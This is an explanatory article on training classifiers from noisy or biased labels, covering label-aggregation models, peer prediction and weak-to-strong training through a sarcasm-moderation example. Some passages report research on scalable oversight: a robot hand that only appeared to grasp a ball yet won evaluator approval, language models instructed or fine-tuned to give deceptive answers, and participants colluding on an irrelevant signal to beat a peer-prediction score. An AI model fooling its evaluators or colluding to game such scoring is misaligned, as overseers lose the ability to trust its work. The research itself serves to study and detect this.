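Nearly all the improvement came from giving each labeller a matrix, and the penalty added only about one percentage point. The penalty mattered more with real labellers. Six sonographers and two non-experts labelled the view shown in 240,000 ultrasound images of the heart. Ordinary training and separate matrices without the penalty both reached 71.0% accuracy, while the full method reached 75.6%. The correct answers were the views on which three more experienced sonographers agreed, so a mistake common to the profession would have counted as correct.

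### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

A developer often has one label for each item and no record of who gave it. A single noise-transition matrix T can then describe the labellers as a group, where T_ij is the probability that an item of true category i receives the label j. If T is known, the developer can change the loss so that training on noisy labels has, on average, the same target as training on true ones. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, credit Natarajan and colleagues with such a correction and Patrini and colleagues with extending it to more than two categories.

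The correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T. For the ordinary comments in the moderation example, each label is wrong 10% of the time. When the label is "harmful", the corrected loss is

1.125 × loss("harmful") − 0.125 × loss("harmless")

and the reverse when the label is "harmless". If a comment is truly harmful, 90% of labels bring the first combination and 10% bring the second. The average works out at exactly loss("harmful"), the loss that a true label would have given.

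The same correction makes the classifier worse on sarcasm. Labellers call these comments harmful 80% of the time. The correction assumes 10% errors in each direction, so the corrected probability of "harmful", q, must satisfy 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.8. This gives q = 0.875, which is higher than the 0.8 that plain label-matching would give. With a separate error matrix for sarcasm that contained the real 80% error rate, the correction would give "harmful" a probability of zero.

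Developers therefore need a good estimate of T. Many methods use anchor points, items that certainly belong to one category. The distribution of labels on the anchor points for category i gives row i of T directly. When no items are known to be anchor points, some methods use the items that a classifier trained on the noisy labels classifies with the highest confidence. In the moderation example, these could include mislabelled sarcastic comments, since nothing in the data marks their labels as mistakes.

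Bucarelli and colleagues estimate T from how often annotators agree. They assume that all annotators share the same symmetric matrix, are right more than half the time in every category and err independently given the truth, and that the share of items in each category is known. The table of how often two annotators give each pair of labels is then M = TᵀDT, where D holds the category shares, and under some further conditions they can solve this for T. With two categories and an error rate e, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

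agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

so

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

On the ordinary comments, two labellers agree 82% of the time, so the formula gives an error rate of 10%, which is correct. Over all 1,000 comments, they agree 80.6% of the time, so the formula gives 11%, but the labellers are actually wrong 17% of the time. The estimate is too low because the formula treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, even when both labellers misread sarcasm.

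### What makes the truth identifiable

Three labellers' votes can be enough to separate the truth from their errors if we assume conditional independence, meaning that their votes on an item are independent given its true label. Labels alone are not enough without such an assumption. With two categories, the unknowns are the share of positive items and each labeller's sensitivity and specificity. Two labellers therefore give five unknowns, but their four possible pairs of votes give only three independent frequencies. Three labellers give seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies, which is enough if each labeller's votes carry some information about the truth.

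The model fits the votes equally well if we swap the two categories and reverse every labeller's error rates, so we have to assume that labellers do better than chance.

In practice this assumption often enters through the starting values or the priors. Starting EM from the majority vote makes it more likely to reach the solution in which most labellers are right. The user's guide to Stan, a language for statistical modelling, recommends a prior under which each labeller's expected accuracy is about 83% when there are two categories. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene model to labels from only two language models, too few for the votes to determine the error rates. The study used priors weighted towards accurate labellers and set the starting values from 400 human labels, so the human labels served as a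 gold standard.

### How sure the method is about sarcasm

Suppose four of the five labellers call a sarcastic comment harmful and one calls it harmless. If the method has learned that everyone errs 10% of the time, and harmful and harmless comments are equally common, each vote for "harmful" multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the vote for "harmless" divides them by 9. The odds are

9⁴ / 9 = 9³ = 729 to 1

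The method therefore gives the wrong answer a probability of 99.9%. With fifteen labellers, a typical vote of twelve to three would give odds of about 387 million to one in favour of the wrong answer.

If half of the ordinary comments are harmful, only 78% of the comments with a four-to-one vote for "harmful" are actually harmful, because most of the other 22% are sarcasm. A majority vote makes the same mistakes but doesn't attach a probability to them. Someone who used the model's probabilities to choose which comments to review again would miss most of the sarcasm.

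Nor does the algorithm discover the problem as it learns the error rates. When it runs on the expected votes in the moderation example, it settles on these values:

| | Truth | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that are harmful | 45% | 55% |
| Harmful comments that a labeller calls harmless | 10% | 12% |
| Harmless comments that a labeller calls harmful | 23% | 10% |

The method has grouped the sarcastic comments with the harmful ones, which makes the labellers look more accurate than they are. Torrance (1994) found the same pattern in a thesis on evaluating medical tests. When observers' errors depend on one another, the method most commonly underestimates their error rates and, if the true prevalence of the disease is below 50%, overestimates that prevalence. If the group also includes independent observers, the method overestimates their error rates. It would do the same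 to a single moderator who understood sarcasm, and would give their labels less weight because they disagreed with the rest.

The wrong account of the votes fits the independence assumption better than the right one. If we sort the comments correctly, two labellers' votes on harmless comments have a correlation of about 0.42, because both tend to mark the sarcastic ones as harmful. If we wrongly count the sarcasm as harmful, the correlation among "harmful" comments is only about 0.01, so the labellers appear almost independent. Training a classifier jointly with the model of the labellers doesn't help, because the classifier learns how to label sarcasm from the same votes and then reinforces them.

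Tanno and colleagues' condition doesn't rule this case out, because averaged over all the comments, labellers apply "harmful" much more often to harmful comments (90%) than to harmless ones (23%). Their proof fails here because it assumes that labellers' errors don't depend on the item, and in this case they do. Tanno and colleagues name this assumption as a limitation of their work.

### Error rates that depend on the item

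Raykar and colleagues also concede that some radiologists are better at particular kinds of lesion, and that almost all of them spot an advanced cancer. One repair is to let accuracy vary with difficulty. GLAD, a model that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes for use with language models as annotators, sets the probability that labeller m is right about item i to

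1 / (1 + exp(−α_m β_i))

where α_m is the labeller's ability and β_i is how easy the item is. As an item gets harder, β falls towards zero and the probability falls towards one half. A capable labeller therefore never does worse than a coin toss, which makes GLAD less confident on hard items but cannot represent sarcasm. Allowing β to be negative would let capable labellers be wrong more often than right. But reversing both the sign of β_i and the item's true category leaves the probability of every vote unchanged, so the votes could never show which items had a negative β.

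A developer who knows which comments are sarcastic can use a separate confusion matrix for those comments. But assuming that labellers do better than chance on sarcasm would again give the wrong answer, so someone also has to supply the correct labels for a few sarcastic comments or say in which direction people misread them.

Such information can reverse the conclusion drawn from a vote. Suppose the developer learns that labellers call 80% of harmless sarcasm and 95% of harmful sarcasm "harmful". Each vote for "harmful" then multiplies the odds of harm by only 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, while each vote for "harmless" divides them by 4. If the odds start even, a four-to-one vote for "harmful" leaves them at about two to one against harm.

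### Labellers who err together

Developers increasingly use large language models (LLMs) to grade text, and combine the verdicts of several such judges as they would human labels. Independence is even less plausible for these judges, because they have often learned from similar data. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), simulated annotators voted independently, and the Dawid-Skene model recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than the majority vote. Its advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points when no annotators were deliberately misleading. The results with real LLM judges are much less consistent. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining 11 to 20 of them. The Dawid-Skene model was right more often than the majority vote on a set of summaries (70.5% against 60.0%), but less often on a set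 of preferences between chatbot answers (55.1% against 70.1%).

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model the dependence directly. They borrow the Ising model from physics, in which neighbouring magnets influence each other. If v_j is 1 when judge j votes "yes" and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes, given the true answer, is proportional to

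exp(Σ_j h_j v_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk v_j v_k)

The number h_j sets how readily judge j votes "yes", and a positive W_jk makes judges j and k more likely to vote "yes" together. If W is the same whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", the best rule is still a weighted vote. If W differs, which judges agree with each other is also evidence about the true answer.

They prove that dependence between judges can matter however many judges there are. In their example, each judge is better than chance. The judges split in a predictable way on negative items and nearly all vote the same way on positive ones, but sometimes that shared vote is "no". A method that assumes independence gets those positive items wrong, and adding judges doesn't help. Modelling the voting pattern fixes the error, because negative items never produce such a lopsided vote.

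They also tested the model on three real tasks with six LLM judges:

| Accuracy | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model with W depending on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Whether a summary is correct | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These are large improvements. The summary task has a real answer key, because factual errors were inserted into the summaries. In the toxicity task, however, a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human annotators marked it as toxic. The toxicity test therefore shows that the model can bring LLM judges' labels closer to the human majority's, but it could not show the model correcting that majority's mistakes.

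Sarcastic comments lack the clue that the theorem relies on, because truly harmful comments also produce lopsided votes for "harmful". A method with an exact model of how the five moderators' errors depend on one another would give a four-to-one vote a 78% probability of "harmful", not 99.9%. That is the right confidence for someone who sees only the votes, and it would help in deciding what to check, but the method would still mislabel the sarcastic comments. It would also have to learn the dependence from something other than the votes.

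In CARE, Zhao and colleagues look for hidden factors that affect many judges at once, such as a liking for long answers. They use the correlations between scores to separate these factors from direct links between a few judges. One version of their method then uses the direct links to sort the judges into three groups that are independent given the hidden factors, which is enough to recover the factors' effects. *VoirDire* (2026), a later paper on LLM judges, credits CARE with modelling these shared factors explicitly and says the Ising models do not.

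However, someone still has to decide which factor is quality and which is bias. Zhao and colleagues assume by default that quality causes the strongest shared variation; one alternative is to identify it using a small set of human-rated examples. In the moderation example, every labeller misreads sarcasm equally often, so the strength and spread of the error would not reveal it as a bias. One of their two versions had the best accuracy on five of the six classification and preference tasks, including 81.4% on the summaries. But the version that relies only on correlations between pairs of judges did worse than a majority vote on three of the six, so a developer without an answer key would also have to know which version to trust.

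### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A confusion matrix describes how often people are wrong but doesn't explain why. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what the evaluator thinks has happened. It cites an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to have grasped it, and people approved. Given what they believed, a learner could conclude that they value grasping the ball rather than having a hand in front of it.

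In the formal version, an evaluator cares about a set of features and gives each one a value R_f. If λ_f(x) is how strongly feature f is really present in x, and ε_f(x) is how strongly the evaluator believes it is, then

true value of x = Σ_f λ_f(x) R_f

evaluator's score for x = Σ_f ε_f(x) R_f

The learner knows λ, ε and the scores. It solves the second equation for R and substitutes the result into the first. This works whenever the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to reveal the value of every feature that matters.

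Lang and Forré illustrate this with an evaluator who scores computer code and misses a security vulnerability in one otherwise valid program. If the evaluator never believes that any program contains a vulnerability, the learner can't infer from the scores how bad vulnerabilities are, and even a learner that rewards vulnerabilities would fit the feedback. Adding one program with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice solves the problem. If valid code scores 2 and valid code with a visible vulnerability scores −3, then a vulnerability lowers the score by 5. The program with the hidden vulnerability should therefore score −3, even though the evaluator gave it 2.

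The same reasoning could correct the moderators' labels. Suppose they call a comment harmful when they think its writer meant to hurt someone, and the developer knows that they mistake harmless sarcasm for this. The learner can then infer from their labels that hurtful intent counts as harm, and if it recognises that a sarcastic writer had no such intent, it will label the comment harmless.

This is the only one of these methods that explains why a four-to-one majority is wrong, but it also needs the most information. The learner must be given a list of the features people care about, how strongly each is actually present, and what people believe about each. Someone who already knows which comments were meant to hurt has most of the answer key. The method is more useful when a model has the facts and lacks only information about people's values, as in the hidden vulnerability example.

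Lang and Forré accept that nobody could write down a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a different belief model can replace the correct one if it can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the correct one could, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity under the replacement. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, which may already contain the concepts that people use. A broader belief model is more likely to include what the evaluators believe, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the correct one, so it may need feedback on a wider range of cases. They support the proposal with mathematics and small invented examples, and leave testing it on real feedback to future work.

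## Scoring answers by what they reveal about other people's answers

Economists have studied the related problem of how to pay people for information that nobody can check. One solution, peer prediction, pays each person according to how much their report reveals about other people's reports. It requires neither the true answer nor an estimate of anyone's error rate. The idea is that if two people look at the same comment, what one learns from it should help predict what the other will say.

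### Why agreement is a bad reward

The obvious scheme, paying people for agreeing, can reward them for not reading. Suppose 5% of the comments on a website are harmful and careful moderators independently err 10% of the time. Two careful moderators agree on 82% of comments. A moderator who calls everything harmless without reading it agrees with a careful colleague on 86%, because the colleague labels 86% of comments harmless. If both moderators do this, they always agree.

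Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, describe a rule called correlated agreement that removes this incentive. Two people, A and B, label many comments. To score A's label for comment n, the organiser checks whether it matches B's label for the same comment. The organiser then picks two different comments at random, n₁ and n₂, and checks whether A's label for the first matches B's label for the second:

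score = [A_n = B_n] − [A_n₁ = B_n₂]

Each bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The second bracket's average measures how often the two would agree out of habit, without looking at the same comment. The careful moderators now average 0.82 − 0.76 = 0.06, while the one who calls everything harmless gets 0.86 − 0.86 = 0. If both stop reading and call everything harmless, each gets 1 − 1 = 0.

If B reports honestly, A does best by reporting honestly too, as long as B is less likely than usual to report one category when A sees the other. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

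An honest labeller can still earn less by answering correctly. In the moderation example, with half of the ordinary comments truly harmful, each labeller averages 0.304. A moderator who made the usual mistakes on ordinary comments but always recognised harmless sarcasm would average 0.261 if she labelled the sarcasm correctly and 0.315 if she called it all harmful. The guarantee doesn't cover her because it assumes that a labeller's verdict is all she knows about a comment, and this moderator also knows which comments her colleagues will misread.

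### Answers that are more popular than people expect

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

The main example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most respondents said yes, probably because they knew Philadelphia as a large, historic city, and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew the capital is Harrisburg, and expected most people to get it wrong. Both groups therefore predicted a high vote for "yes". The actual vote was lower, so "no" was surprisingly popular.

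To see why this should work, imagine two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 90% of people say so. In the other it isn't, and 60% still say that it is. People know these percentages but don't know which world they live in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, the vote for "yes" comes in at 60%, below the predictions. More generally, let v be an answer's share of the vote if it is right and w its share if it is wrong. Someone who gives the answer a probability of c will predict a share of

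c·v + (1 − c)·w

An answer should be more popular when it is right than when it is wrong, so v is greater than w. Anyone who is less than certain that the answer is right therefore predicts a share below v. If the answer is right, its actual share is v, which is higher than the average prediction.

Asking people how confident they are is not enough. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions with the same votes and the same confidence but opposite correct answers:

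| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| People who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |

Only the last row distinguishes the two questions. The numbers come from a model of ideal respondents, so the researchers also tested real people. Three groups of students and other members of two universities judged statements about the 50 state capitals, 39 online workers answered 80 trivia questions, and 25 dermatologists diagnosed 80 skin lesions from photographs. Art professionals and graduate students estimated the prices of 90 artworks.

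Overall, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. The reduction was 48% on state capitals, but each of those statements named the state's largest city, a kind of misleading clue that the rule handles well. It was 14% on trivia, where respondents had predicted a nearly even split for most questions, which gave the rule little information for correcting the majority. Where the researchers also recorded confidence, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

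The art results show how the surprisingly popular rule corrects a shared bias. Expensive works are rare, so people guess low when they are unsure, and a vote counts that assumption once for every person. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority vote of professionals had only a 10% chance. The surprisingly popular rule required only about 25% of the votes to call a work expensive, which removed the bias.

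Now take a harmless sarcastic comment that 80% of people call harmful. Suppose those people expect 95% of others to agree with them, while the other 20%, who recognise the sarcasm, expect 80% to call it harmful. The average expectation is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%

"Harmless" gets 20% of the votes against an expected 8%, so it wins.

This works only if the minority knows that it is a minority. If the people who said "harmless" expected 90% of others to agree with them, the average prediction for "harmful" would fall to 78%. "Harmful" would then win, because its actual share of 80% would be higher than predicted. The more the majority overestimates agreement, the less accurately the minority has to know its position. When the majority expects 95% agreement, it is enough for the minority to think that opinion is evenly divided. When the majority expects 85%, the minority has to expect more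 than 60% of people to say "harmful".

With the original expectations and only five labellers, the rule would label about 67 of the 100 sarcastic comments correctly, compared with about six for the majority vote. It would miss the other 33 because they get no votes for "harmless". A developer could then train a classifier on the answers the rule selects instead of the votes.

However, the rule could also spoil labels that are already right. Suppose four people correctly call an ordinary comment harmful and expect 95% of others to agree. The fifth mistakenly says "harmless" and expects 30% to say "harmful". The average expectation is 82%, slightly above the actual 80%, so the rule selects "harmless". A single mistake produces a four-to-one vote on about 295 of the 900 ordinary comments, so if labellers overestimate agreement on these comments, the rule could spoil more labels than it repairs.

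The predictions supply information that the labels lack. In the community where the votes are the same but the sarcasm really is harmful, those who miss the harm presumably don't realise that most people see it. If they expect 20% to say "harmful" and everyone else expects 75%, the average prediction is 64%. The actual share is 80%, which is higher than predicted, so the rule keeps the majority's correct answer.

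The rule has more trouble with a minority that is wrong and knows it is unpopular. People who think the moon landings were faked usually know that most people disagree, and this could make their answer surprisingly popular. The proof excludes such cases by assuming ideal respondents who agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be under each answer. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is limited by the respondents' information and competence. If the minority has a different sense of humour, the rule will still pick one answer as correct, although nobody is mistaken.

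A respondent could also manipulate the result by predicting few votes for a favourite answer. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people by the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that Prelec introduced in 2004. It rewards predictions for accuracy and scores each answer by

log(actual share of votes / predicted share of votes)

On the sarcastic comment, "harmless" scores log(20/8), or 0.92, and "harmful" scores log(80/92), or −0.14. The 2004 method was meant to get honest answers to subjective questions. The later work claims that a high score is also evidence that the answer is true.

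### Turning the payment into a training loss

Most existing datasets contain labels but no predictions of other people's labels. Liu and Guo therefore adapted correlated agreement, which needs only the labels. They treat the classifier as one of the two people and the human labels as the other's reports. Their peer loss takes the ordinary loss on an item and subtracts the loss on a randomly mismatched item and label:

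peer loss = loss(f(x_n), label_n) − loss(f(x_n₁), label_n₂)

Here f(x) is the classifier's output for item x. A classifier that calls everything harmful does equally well on the matched and mismatched pairs, so it gains nothing when "harmful" is the common label.

The subtraction also removes the effect of label noise that depends only on the true category. Suppose labellers call a harmful comment harmless with probability a, and a harmless one harmful with probability b, whatever the comment. The expected loss on their labels is then

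(1 − a − b) × expected loss on the true labels + K

where K is the average of a × loss("harmless") + b × loss("harmful") over all comments. K depends on the classifier's outputs but not on which label goes with which comment, so it is the same for the mismatched pairs. The subtraction cancels it:

expected peer loss on human labels = (1 − a − b) × expected peer loss on true labels

As long as a + b is less than 1, the same classifier minimises both sides. Unlike corrections based on a noise-transition matrix, this method doesn't require the developer to know a or b.

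Minimising the peer loss does not always minimise mistakes. When the loss counts wrong answers, the peer loss gives equal weight to the error rates in the two categories. Liu and Guo prove that this yields the most accurate classifier available if the categories are equally common. Otherwise, its error rate exceeds the best possible by at most the difference between the two categories' shares. This is a weak guarantee: if 70% of comments are harmless, it allows up to 40 percentage points of extra error. Giving the subtracted term a different weight fixes this in theory, but the right weight depends on the labels' unknown error rates, so Liu and Guo tune it on held-out noisy labels.

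They tested peer loss on labels they had corrupted at fixed rates for each category. On the Splice dataset, with balanced categories and 40% of the labels in each flipped, peer loss reached 81.9% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for cross-entropy. It even beat a correction that used the true error rates (75.4%). The gain was much smaller on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where peer loss reached 83.8% and cross-entropy 82.1% with 40% of labels changed at random.

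The proof's assumption fails for sarcasm, because labellers misread harmless comments far more often when they are sarcastic. If the loss counts disagreements, the classifier lowers its peer loss by calling a kind of comment harmful whenever people use that label for it more often than they do overall. In the moderation example, 53% of all labels are "harmful", compared with 80% of labels on sarcastic comments. A classifier that is right on ordinary comments but calls all sarcasm harmful therefore has an expected peer loss of −0.387, which is better than a perfect classifier's −0.333. Peer loss compares the vote on sarcasm with the average vote on all comments, which doesn't reflect how people misread sarcasm. The surprisingly popular rule can do better because it compares the vote with what people expected for that particular comment.

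A related loss uses a determinant to measure how much the classifier's answers reveal about the labels. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *L_DMI*, make a table Q of how often each answer occurs with each label, and define the loss as

−log |det Q|

If the classifier's answers are unrelated to the labels, the determinant is zero and the loss is infinite. Suppose 10% of medical images show cancer, and a careless annotator labels every benign image correctly but also labels 90% of the cancers benign. A classifier that always answers "benign" agrees with 99% of these labels, compared with 91% for a perfect classifier. But its determinant is zero and the perfect classifier's is 0.009, so the perfect classifier has the lower loss.

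Xu and colleagues prove that label noise adds only a constant to this loss if the noise depends only on the true category and the labels still carry information about every category. On a million clothing photographs labelled using sellers' text, their method reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for cross-entropy. With two categories, though, the determinant has half the magnitude of the expected peer loss that counts disagreements, so the determinant loss makes the same mistake on sarcasm. Because it ignores the determinant's sign, it also can't distinguish a classifier from one that always gives the opposite answer.

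Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some other category system might explain the labels in the same way as the true one, and that without a further assumption no algorithm could tell the two apart. In the moderation example, "what most people call harmful" explains the labels better than actual harm does. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) shows that the best classifier under the determinant loss gives each item a probability of zero or one, however divided the labellers are, so its probabilities would not help locate mistakes either.

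### Language models as one another's peers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a paper from January 2026, apply peer prediction to language models. The models whose answers are under evaluation are the participants. For each question, every participant takes a turn as the source, whose answer receives a score, and as the target, whose answer has to be predicted. A separate model, the expert, makes the prediction. The score for the source is

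log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

where P is the probability that the expert gives to the target's exact answer. The expert sees the question in both cases, along with answers to a few earlier questions, so the score measures only how much the source's answer improves the prediction.

Qiu and colleagues argue that an informed source has an advantage because it can explain how less informed ones will go wrong. For example, a student who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make. They prove that if everyone has the same prior beliefs about which answers are likely to occur together, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and the one with the highest expected reward. If those beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts from the same population.

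They tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, taken from existing test sets such as MATH and MMLU. They turned the multiple-choice questions into open ones and kept the correct answers out of the scoring. Participants wrote out their reasoning, typically in 300 to 1,000 words.

Qiu and colleagues' most surprising result is that a weaker expert can be better at detecting deception. They told some participant models to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. When they asked a model to grade the answers directly, it did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still separated honest from deceptive answers when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. They compare the expert to a juror. A weak juror depends on the witness, so an honest witness helps a lot and a liar does a lot of damage, whereas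 a capable juror can work out the answer alone.

The trend is less regular for individual pairs of models. When the expert had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter model outscored its deceptive version on 80% of questions. When the expert was a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, that figure fell to 44%, although the participants were still more than twice the expert's size.

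Detecting lies is also easier than detecting mistakes. For participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct:

| Size of the expert or grader (parameters) | 135 million | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Direct grading | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

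With the two largest experts, correct answers tended to get lower peer-prediction scores than wrong ones. A developer without an answer key would not see this. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a small set of tasks with known answers to choose the expert. They also averaged scores and accuracy within each field and found a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

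For the training experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then generated new answers with four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored these answers with an expert model of only 135 million parameters. Using 120,000 paired answers, they trained the fine-tuned model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, and more of it than training on grades from either the same small model or a 7-billion-parameter one.

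The result is notable for such a small expert, but the model had known the right answers before it was trained to deceive, and three of the four copies were answering honestly. Peer-prediction training hardly changed models that had not learned to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can bring back knowledge a model already had, but not whether it can correct a mistake that all the participants share.

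In the moderation example, it would reinforce such a mistake. Suppose the participants make the same mistakes as the labellers and give only their verdicts, and the expert can't read the comments but knows how often verdicts match. On a sarcastic comment, a source that says "harmful" scores 0.16 on average, while one that correctly says "harmless" scores −0.65. If the expert can recognise sarcasm and already expects an 80% vote for "harmful", both verdicts score zero. With the expert that can't read the comments, a source could score higher by explaining that the comment is sarcastic and that most readers will miss this. But it would score the same for predicting the misreading without saying which verdict is right.

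### When everyone reports the same wrong thing

Participants can also score well by coordinating on something irrelevant. Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, imagine teaching assistants who grade the same exams separately and expect a reward for agreeing. If each thinks the others give higher marks for neat handwriting, even those who know the subject have a reason to do the same.

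Without any trusted labels, no method of this general kind can always tell informed workers from prejudiced ones. The proof compares two situations. In the first, everyone is informed and reports the truth. In the second, everyone reports a shared prejudice that has the same distribution as the truth in the first. The reports look identical, so a method that accepts the honest workers must also accept the prejudiced ones.

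Correlated agreement stops people from giving the same answer to everything, but it doesn't stop them from basing their answers on some other signal they can all see. Suppose half of the comments contain a swear word, and the moderators agree to call exactly those comments harmful. Their answers match whenever they rate the same comment and half the time when they rate different ones, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, well above the 0.304 they would get by reading the comments. The proof by Qiu and colleagues that honesty scores highest doesn't rule this out, because it considers only lies based on a participant's own honest answer, and a swear word is a separate signal.

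Qiu and colleagues also leave collusion out of their theorems, but they varied the number of deceptive participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant was lying and higher when two or three were. A 360-million-parameter expert did better. Even when most of the others were lying, a participant generally scored higher by switching to honesty, although a lone honest participant did not reliably outscore three liars.

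Language models can give the same wrong answer without colluding, because models that learned from similar data are likely to share misconceptions. One model's wrong answer can then predict the others' answers well. Using models from different families helps only if they learned different mistakes. Qiu and colleagues found that their method still worked with three model families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, but the deceptive ones had been told to lie rather than sharing a sincere mistake.

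Della Penna and Reid show that a small set of trusted labels is enough to rule out the prejudiced equilibrium, because workers who report the prejudice will contradict it. Knowing what the prejudice is would also work, because the organiser could then look for people who follow it. For the moderators, the trusted labels would have to include some of the sarcastic comments, because labellers who misread sarcasm are as accurate as anybody else on ordinary comments.

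## Letting the learner keep its own confident answers

A classifier built on a large pretrained language model has learned from a great deal of text before it receives its first moderation label, so it may already recognise sarcasm that the labellers miss. Training it to match the labels tends to erase this advantage, because the penalty is largest where the model confidently contradicts a label. Some loss functions soften the penalty by making the model's own prediction part of the target. This approach relies on the model being right often enough to be worth following when it disagrees with the label.

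### Mixing the label with the prediction

Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, replaced each label with a mixture:

target = β × label + (1 − β) × prediction

The network then minimises cross-entropy against this target, which changes as its predictions change. In the "hard" version of this bootstrapping loss, the prediction counts as 1 for the category to which the network currently gives the highest probability and 0 for the rest. The "soft" version uses the network's probabilities, which amounts to adding a penalty for uncertainty.

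Reed and colleagues give the example of photographs in which annotators drew boxes around some people and missed others. If two people look alike and only one has a box, a network can lower its ordinary loss only by finding a difference between them, which works against learning what people look like. The mixed target reduces the harm from the missing box. In a person-detection test, hard bootstrapping raised average precision, a score that penalizes both missed people and false alarms, from 30.9% to 44.6%. However, a cruder fix that ignored the network's four most confident predictions in each image reached 44.1%.

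The gains were smaller on facial expressions, where people often disagree about the emotion. Accuracy rose from 85.3% to 86.8% with the hard version and to 85.6% with the soft one. On handwritten digits with deliberately corrupted labels, the hard version worked best with β = 0.8, so the given label still made up four-fifths of the target. Reed and colleagues warn that too much scepticism about labels risks producing "a delusional agent".

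### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a similar loss to train large language models on labels from much smaller ones. They call the source of the labels the weak supervisor and the more capable model trained on them the strong student. For a question with two possible answers, 0 and 1, let f be the student's probability that the answer is 1, and w the supervisor's. The auxiliary confidence loss is

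loss = (1 − α) × CE(w, f) + α × CE(f̂, f)

where CE(a, f) is the cross-entropy of the student's prediction f against the target a. The hardened prediction f̂ is 1 if f is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The first term trains the student to match the label, and the second trains it to be more confident in the answer it already favours.

The weight α rises linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns only from the labels at first, which presumably gives it time to learn what the task is. Burns and colleagues reset the threshold for every batch (a small group of examples processed together) so that exactly half of the batch's predictions are above it.

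The two terms can be combined into a single cross-entropy with a mixed target, as in hard bootstrapping:

target = (1 − α) × w + α × f̂

Suppose an item's label is 1, the student's prediction is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5. The hardened prediction is 0, so the target is 1 − α. Training pushes the prediction towards the target, with a force proportional to the distance between them:

| Weight on self-training (α) | Target | Target minus prediction | Final answer, if this were the only item |
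|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.70 | Agrees with the label |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.45 | Agrees with the label |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.20 | Undecided |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.05 | Disagrees with the label |

With a weight of 0.25, the prediction rises past 0.5, the hardened prediction flips to 1, and the target becomes 1 as well. So, considering this item alone, the model keeps disagreeing with the label only if the weight is above 0.5. A less certain label lowers this threshold. If the label is 0.8 instead of 1, any weight above 0.375 is enough.

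The adaptive threshold can change this result. If most of the other predictions in the batch are below 0.2, a prediction of 0.3 falls in the upper half. The hardened prediction is then 1, and both terms push the student towards the label.

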